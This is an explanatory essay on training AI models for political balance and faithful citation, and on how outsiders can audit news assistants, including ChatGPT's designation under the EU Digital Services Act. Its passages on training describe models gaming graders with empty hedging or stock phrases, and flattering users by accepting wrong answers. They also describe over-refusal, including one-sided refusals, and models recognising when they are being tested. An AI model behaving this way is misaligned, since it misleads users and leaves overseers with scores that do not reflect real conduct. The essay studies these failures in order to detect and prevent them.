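Training examples are rarely free of slant, whether they come from newspapers or human raters. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues tested a way to limit the effect of this slant on a model. They labelled each training example with the political perspective behind it. After training, they asked the model to write for an unbiased evaluator, a label it had never seen before.

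The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of deliberately slanted answers from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive label, for instance, requests for progressive arguments got strong answers and requests for conservative arguments got weak ones. They then trained three versions of the model on these answers, one without labels, one with the correct labels, and one with the labels in random order. They included the last version to check whether any benefit came merely from adding text to the prompt.

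| Version of the model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Not trained on the slanted answers | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The correct labels raised the score by 15 percentage points and the shuffled labels did not help, so the model seems to have learned what the labels meant. But training on slanted answers without labels had lowered the score by about 32 points, and the correct labels recovered less than half of that. Developers should remove slanted examples where they can and use labels for whatever slant remains.

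The result also may not apply to leading assistants. The model was small, and a Claude model graded answers from models that had learned from another Claude model's writing, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style. Harris and colleagues take the results to show the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

The technique also carries a political risk, because a model that responds to the label "unbiased" responds to "strongly conservative" or "strongly progressive" too. Whoever writes the hidden label could slant the news for every user with a few words, which is another reason for companies to publish their system instructions.

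### Training for faithful citation and source choice

Developers have published much less about training models to cite faithfully than about political balance, and the best-known experiments are old. In one of them, *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotations for its answers. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the model's answers to those written by the people who had demonstrated the task.

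*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Google DeepMind, 2022) went further by requiring its model, GopherCite, to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a document, which software could check. Raters compared answers by how plausible they were and how well the quotation supported them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the kind they preferred. On one set of factual questions, 80% of GopherCite's answers were high quality. The figure rose to 90% when the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

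A news assistant could be trained the same way. A grader would check whether the cited page supports each claim, and the model would lose reward for each claim that isn't supported. The developer would have to reward completeness too, because a model can raise its share of supported claims by making fewer and safer ones. An answer with two trivial claims, both supported, would score 100%, while one with nine supported claims out of ten would score 90% and might be far more useful.

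Faithful citation is only part of accuracy. DeepMind's researchers warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. For example, a model could quote a Kalamazoo Beacon article perfectly and still give a false answer if the article is wrong.

Evidence on training models to choose better sources is even scarcer. Researchers have mostly tested instructions, which had only a limited effect in the Icelandic study and in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. But the method Khan and colleagues used suggests a way to train models. A developer could show the model the same article under several outlets' names and reward it for judging the text consistently, while using separate examples to teach it when an outlet's record should count. Nobody has shown that this works in a live assistant, where the search index limits which sources the model can choose.

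Companies test whether a model searches at all. In April 2026 Anthropic asked two Claude models more than 600 questions about the midterms, and the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of the questions. The test didn't measure whether they found good sources or reported them correctly. Claude still made many mistakes in the October test of voting information.

### Empty hedging, refusals and pleasing the grader

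A model under pressure to appear balanced may stop telling users anything definite. Suppose a developer rewards a pair of essays for their average quality and subtracts a penalty for the difference between them:

$$r=\frac{q_1+q_2}{2}-\lambda\,|q_1-q_2|$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quality of each essay from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A good essay (0.9) and a mediocre one (0.5) have an average of 0.7 and a difference of 0.4. Two vague essays (0.3 each) have an average of 0.3 and no difference. If $\lambda$ is 1, both pairs earn 0.3. If $\lambda$ is 2, the vague pair still earns 0.3, but the more informative pair earns −0.1. Two good essays would earn 0.9 with either penalty, but a model that can't yet write two good essays may learn to write two vague ones instead.

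One of Anthropic's published measures counts how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, and Anthropic treats a higher figure as better. The grader's scale runs from 1, a clear and direct argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Scores of 4 and 5 both count towards the total. The measure is useful for detecting one-sided answers, but a developer who trained a model to maximize it would get empty answers such as "experts disagree about tariffs."

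Refusing is the other safe choice for a model. If a grader penalizes slanted answers severely and refusals only mildly, the model will learn to refuse whenever a subject looks risky. Developers can penalize refusals directly, and both companies measure them. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political requests without a system prompt, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. A grader should also check whether refusals are one-sided. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models refused to write against a position nearly three times as often as they refused to write for it, although three of the 11 models accounted for most of those refusals.

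The hardest failure to detect is a model that learns what its grader rewards instead of the norm. Suppose a grader mistakes one empty answer in 50 for a balanced one because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". Over thousands of practice answers, the model will sometimes use that phrase and get a reward it shouldn't. Training will then make the phrase more common, which raises the score without making the answers fairer.

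Harris and colleagues created an extreme version of this problem with simple addition. A user gave an answer to a sum such as 4 + 5, and the model had to say whether it was right. The researchers set the rewards so that always agreeing would earn as much on average as answering honestly. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, about the same as before. When the researchers instead trained the model with labels showing how much the evaluator rewarded agreement, then asked it to answer for an evaluator who did not reward agreement at all, it accepted 21.6%. But three of the nine training runs barely improved, so the method was unreliable even for sums, which, unlike political questions, have one correct answer that can reveal flattery.

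Using the same test for training and public reporting makes this failure more likely. Anthropic has published its 1,350 pairs, so others can repeat its work, but any developer could also train on them. A company should keep some questions out of training, change graders periodically, and have people from both parties read a sample of the answers. The test should also include questions on which a balanced-sounding answer is wrong. If a user asks whether the tariffs doubled food prices, an answer that presents "both sides" should get no credit unless it also says that prices rose 3%.

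## How can outsiders check an assistant that millions use?

A company that tests its own assistant chooses the questions, the grader and which results to publish. An audit is a systematic test by someone who did not build the system. Researchers have developed several ways to audit social media feeds and video sites. These methods must be adapted for assistants, but they help avoid much the same mistakes.

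### How researchers audit feeds

The cheapest method is to program automated accounts to watch certain videos and record what the recommender system shows them next. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 such experiments for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), with accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Some accounts began by watching Democratic videos and others Republican ones. Over the roughly 394,000 videos that followed, the Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content that matched their party than the Democratic accounts did, while the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing party. Likes, shares and other public signs of popularity didn't explain the gap.

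Programmed accounts don't lose interest or stop watching as people do, so nobody outside TikTok knows how many real users had feeds like these. The researchers also couldn't see how long real people watched each video. Viewers' habits might have produced the imbalance without anyone at TikTok intending to help a political party.

Data donation lets researchers study real users instead of artificial ones. Volunteers install a browser extension or hand over their account history so researchers can see what they were shown. In a 2023 study, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked the YouTube use of 1,181 Americans in 2020. About 6% of them watched a video from an extremist channel. Most of that viewing came from a very small group, who often subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube seldom recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe. The extension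 couldn't record what people watched in the phone app, and people who agree to such monitoring may not be typical.

Donated records also can't show what a person would have watched without the recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) by having several automated accounts, or bots, watch the videos in a real person's history. One bot then kept copying that person's choices, while the others clicked only on what YouTube recommended. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. So users' own preferences explained most of the partisan viewing. But the study can't show whether YouTube's algorithm pushed people towards extremes before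 the company changed it in 2019.

The most powerful method needs the platform's help. From 2016 Twitter kept a random group of users, nearly 2 million of them active each day, on a feed that showed the newest posts first. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, used this group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2021) to measure how much the ranked feed increased the reach of politicians' posts. In Britain, ranking increased the reach of Labour politicians' posts by 112% and of Conservatives' by 176%. In Canada the figures were 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

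Twitter's experiment randomly assigned real users to groups, which outsiders can't do alone, but it didn't explain why the right gained more. The comparison group also wasn't fully isolated from the algorithm, because its members read posts by people whose own feeds Twitter had ranked. And the study depended on the company's willingness to run it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company laid off nearly all of the ethics team that had presented the results.

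### What changes with an assistant

An auditor of a video feed can list every video an account received and label each one. An assistant's answers can't be listed this way, because people can ask it anything and it writes a new answer each time. The auditor has to choose which questions to ask, and that choice can determine the result in advance, as NewsGuard's choice of questions about partisan sites partly did.

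An assistant can also give different answers to the same question on the same afternoon. Suppose it gives a slanted answer to a tariff question 30% of the time. An auditor who asks once will probably miss the slant, and one who asks five times will still miss it about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$).

Conversations with an assistant are private, unlike most posts on Twitter, and a test on a new account misses any effect of memory. A company can also change the model, its instructions or its search provider between weekly tests. An auditor who then gets different results can't tell which change caused them without the company's records.

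Some models can also recognize tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading models of the time could distinguish test questions from ordinary use far better than chance. A question like "Present both sides of US tariff policy" looks more like a test than "did the tariffs do anything to grocery prices lol". Auditors could disguise their tests by using ordinary accounts and wording, but OpenAI's terms prohibit extracting ChatGPT's output automatically. If auditors use the developer interface instead, a company can object, as Anthropic did after the voting test, that users of the app might have received better answers.

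### Designing the audit

Suppose auditors want to test whether an assistant treats conservative and progressive users alike when they ask about tariffs and other disputed policies. Before collecting any answers, the auditors should publish what they will count as a difference. They might measure how often the assistant opens with the government's case, how often it cites a source that supports its claim, and how often it refuses to answer. An auditor who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the assistant look bad. With 20 measures and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a perfectly fair assistant would fail one on average.

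Auditors should draw their questions from real use, through donated conversations or search records. If 1.3% to 5% of queries seek news, as Minici and colleagues estimate, auditors need roughly 40,000 to 154,000 queries to find 2,000 about news. They should add questions that few people ask but where a wrong answer does serious damage, such as those about county judges or registration deadlines. They should report results for the two sets separately, because only the first can show how often ordinary users meet a problem.

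The auditors can copy the YouTube design by giving two accounts the same history, except for a few conversations that reveal the user's politics, and then asking both accounts each question. Any systematic difference in the answers comes from those conversations. Invented histories are tidier than real ones, so some results are worth checking against histories that people donate.

**Runs, languages and dates.** Asking 2,000 questions five times each, with four profiles, in six languages and on four dates, would produce 960,000 answers. Auditors can instead test a random sample of these combinations and still estimate the average effect of each factor. They should repeat part of the test after every major update, and more often before an election, since the Ballot Brief became a common source within weeks. They need to save each answer's full text, links and date, along with any information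 the product provides about its model.

A model will have to do most of the grading, and its mistakes can look like bias in the assistant. If no answers were slanted but the grader wrongly flagged 5% of those written for progressives and 8% of those written for conservatives, the audit would show a three-point gap that doesn't exist. To detect such an error reliably, people would have to read about 1,000 unslanted answers written for each group. These readers should come from both parties and shouldn't know which profile received which answer.

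Auditors should publish only some of their questions and keep the rest secret, since developers could train on the full set. If an assistant passes 98% of the published questions and 90% of equally hard secret ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the published set. The developer receives each secret question as soon as an auditor asks it. Questions sent from ordinary accounts are hard to pick out among millions of others, but auditors should still replace them after each round.

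### How many answers are enough?

Suppose 50% of the answers for one group open with the government's case and 52% for the other. The number of answers needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.50 and 0.52, the formula gives

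$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.2500+0.2496)}{0.0004}\approx 9{,}800$$

That is roughly 10,000 answers per group, or 20,000 in all. Smaller differences quickly become expensive, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

| Rates compared | Difference | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 380 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% | 1 point | 39,200 |

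By this standard, the EBU's study, with about 680 answers per assistant, could reliably detect gaps of around eight points between two assistants, which was more than enough to detect Gemini's sourcing problems. NewsGuard's 24 answers per chatbot could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more. If each journalist judged as many answers as in the EBU's study, 20,000 answers would require about 1,800 journalists, so large audits need model graders.

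The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to repeated runs of one question are correlated, so each adds less information than an answer to a new question. If auditors ask each question ten times and the correlation between runs is 0.5, they need $1+9\times0.5=5.5$ times as many answers, or about 54,000 per group. More questions are therefore usually a better use of money than more runs, although a few runs of each question are needed to measure how much the answers vary.

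Asking both profiles the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the assistant opens with the government's case only for the conservative on 6% of questions, only for the progressive on 4%, and treats the two alike on the other 90%. The gap is still two points, but about 2,000 questions are now enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if the assistant's answers vary a lot from run to run, because the two profiles will then often get different answers by chance.

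If a main gateway answered 10 million political questions a day, even a two-percentage-point difference would change the opening of 200,000 of those answers.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

European law will soon give outsiders some of the access that Twitter once granted voluntarily. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service in that group.

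The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. That includes written answers. The European Commission notes in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT responds to prompts partly by searching the web, and calls it a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine under the DSA". OpenAI did not dispute this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for a very large search engine.

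The Commission could have tried to call ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content, for which platforms have liability protection. But the search engine label may leave most conversation uncovered, according to a *Politico* report that Stan cites. If someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply, but if they go on to discuss whom to vote for, it may not.

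Such a boundary would be close to unworkable for news. Many of the errors in the EBU's study arose when an assistant turned its sources into prose, so an audit that stopped at retrieval would miss them. The Act's wording supports a broader reading, because it requires companies to assess risks from their service "and its related systems". Two legal specialists, Vermeulen and Lemoine, see a case for treating the chat function as one of those systems (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The Commission has not yet settled the point.

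OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, which the Commission gives as "by January 2027". By then it must have completed its first assessment of the systemic risks ChatGPT creates. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Turning on memory by default for news questions might well count as such a function.

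Several of the listed risks matter for a news gateway. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) quote the duty to consider negative effects "on civic discourse and electoral processes". Another provision covers media freedom and pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects publishers' visibility. If OpenAI finds a risk, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

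Outside researchers gain access in two ways. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is public on the service. That right is much more useful for studying a site like Reddit than for studying ChatGPT, where almost nothing that users see is public, so vetted access will matter most for ChatGPT. Researchers could use it to find out, for instance, how often ChatGPT cited each newspaper in a country during an election month, or what changed after OpenAI replaced a model.

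Some duties written for feeds are hard to apply to an assistant. Very large services must offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that letting users switch off memory and open a temporary chat might satisfy this. But people can reveal their job, health and politics in a single conversation, and the assistant will use that information until the conversation ends. OpenAI must also publish a record of the advertisements it runs. Olaizola Rosenblat would like the record to include the "context hints" that advertisers use to describe the conversations they want to appear beside. Outsiders could then see whether, for example, a group linked to a political party had asked to advertise next to questions about tariffs.

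### What went wrong with earlier audits

The DSA also requires an independent audit every year. According to Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, the company pays for it and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't accept fees that depend on the result, and can't serve the same company for more than ten years in a row. They must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A company that rejects a recommendation has to explain why.

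KPMG, an accounting firm that performs these audits, counted negative overall reports for 18 of 19 services in the first round, published in late 2024. But the verdicts on systemic risk, which matter most for news, were mostly favourable. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) covers all 19 reports and finds that only X received a negative opinion on those duties. A service can easily fail on other obligations while its auditor approves its risk assessment.

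Those approvals mean less than they appear to, because auditors mainly checked whether a company had a documented process and followed it. The clearest example in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), a lawyer's reading of most of the reports, is EY's audit of Facebook. EY and Meta agreed that EY would not interpret the law, so EY used the Act's wording as its standard, with Meta's own definitions of vague terms such as "promptly". An equivalent audit of ChatGPT could confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for assessing election risks without anyone asking ChatGPT about an election.

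The auditors were most reluctant to assess the most important technology, the services' algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to express any opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may behave inconsistently or contain biases, but Holznagel objects that this is a reason to test them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in reports on other services.

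In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to methods that accountants developed for financial records. An auditor can inspect an approval procedure once because it will normally work the same way tomorrow, but a recommender system responds to each user and keeps changing. Relying on a company's own documents to check the company can also be circular. The paper cites research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing with simulated users, much like the bots in the TikTok and YouTube studies.

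Readers also had difficulty checking the auditors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticizes the first round for neglecting product design and giving too little detail on data, metrics and methods. Tech Policy Press's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that auditors applied different expectations to the same requirement, so a pass from one firm may not mean the same as a pass from another.

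X is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes audits will restrain a powerful gateway. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X declined to act on the findings, citing the Commission's open investigation and the unsettled law, and hired another firm, BDO, for the following year. BDO followed guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong, and gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. Auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had also withheld such conclusions in the first round. The firms argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. As a result, when the Commission investigates a service, the yearly audit can leave out a conclusion on the conduct that prompted the investigation.

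In fairness, the law was new, and auditors had no agreed standard for a good risk assessment. A third round of reports appeared at the end of November 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe them as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Their team has built a searchable library that people can connect to an AI assistant, which should make it easier to compare OpenAI's first report with Google's.

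*From First to Second Iteration*, an analysis by two European civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, suggests some questions to ask about that report. Does the company look for risks in its own design, or only in misuse by others? For ChatGPT, a list of propaganda networks that OpenAI had banned would cover misuse but not design. Could anyone measure whether the company's remedies work? An auditor could check "we reduced answers citing undisclosed campaign sites from 20% to 5%," but not "we prioritize reliable sources."

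The audits also come out late. Duties for the first group of services began in August 2023, and their audit reports came out about 15 months later. At the same pace, the public would see ChatGPT's first audit in about spring 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the audited model more than once.

### Who should do the checking?

| Checker | What it can examine | Who pays | Main weakness |
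|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Internal records and systems, by legal order | The public or a fee on companies | Slow, and open to political pressure |
| Auditor hired by the company | Internal records and systems, for the yearly audit | The company | The company can replace a critical one |
| Broadcasters | The answers anyone can get | Broadcasters | They compete with assistants for audiences |
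| Academics | Public answers, and internal data if vetted | Universities and research funders | Slow to publish, and dependent on access |

Of the checkers in the table, only regulators can force a company to open its records and then punish it. The Commission has used that power slowly. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million for breaches of transparency rules, two years later. The questions about systemic risk were still undecided. *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, a DSA Observatory review of elections in Romania, Germany and Poland, calls the Act's record sobering and notes that the system relies on platforms' assessments of themselves. A regulator that decides which political answers are fair also invites the abuses seen under the Fairness Doctrine. It is safer for officials to ensure that good tests take place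 and that companies publish the results than to judge the answers themselves.

Hired auditors can see things that no outside test reveals, such as whether the published instructions are complete or whether a licensing deal affects ranking. Their dependence on the client is a flaw in the arrangement, not necessarily in the auditors, and would largely disappear if a regulator assigned them and paid them from a levy. The EU already charges the largest services a yearly fee for supervision, so this would not require a new kind of tax.

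Broadcasters have contributed hundreds of journalists who can recognize a misquotation of their own work, which neither group offers. Because broadcasters have an interest in the result, they should not only hide the assistants' names but also mix in some answers written by people and let outsiders regrade a sample. Academics have less at stake commercially and have produced most of the methods described above, but companies can shut them out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension, saying they had broken its privacy rules. Legal rights of access make it harder for companies to shut researchers out in Europe, though a vetted researcher still has to wait for a regulator to approve each request.

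For a main news gateway, I would not leave the whole job to any one of them, and the work divides fairly naturally.

A university group or another independent body could hold the secret questions and run the tests every month through ordinary accounts. Journalists from competing outlets and readers from different political parties would check the graders. The regulator would appoint an auditor to compare the findings with the company's internal records, and would step in if the company refused access or failed to fix a serious fault. The monthly results should go straight to the public so that voters can use them before an election.
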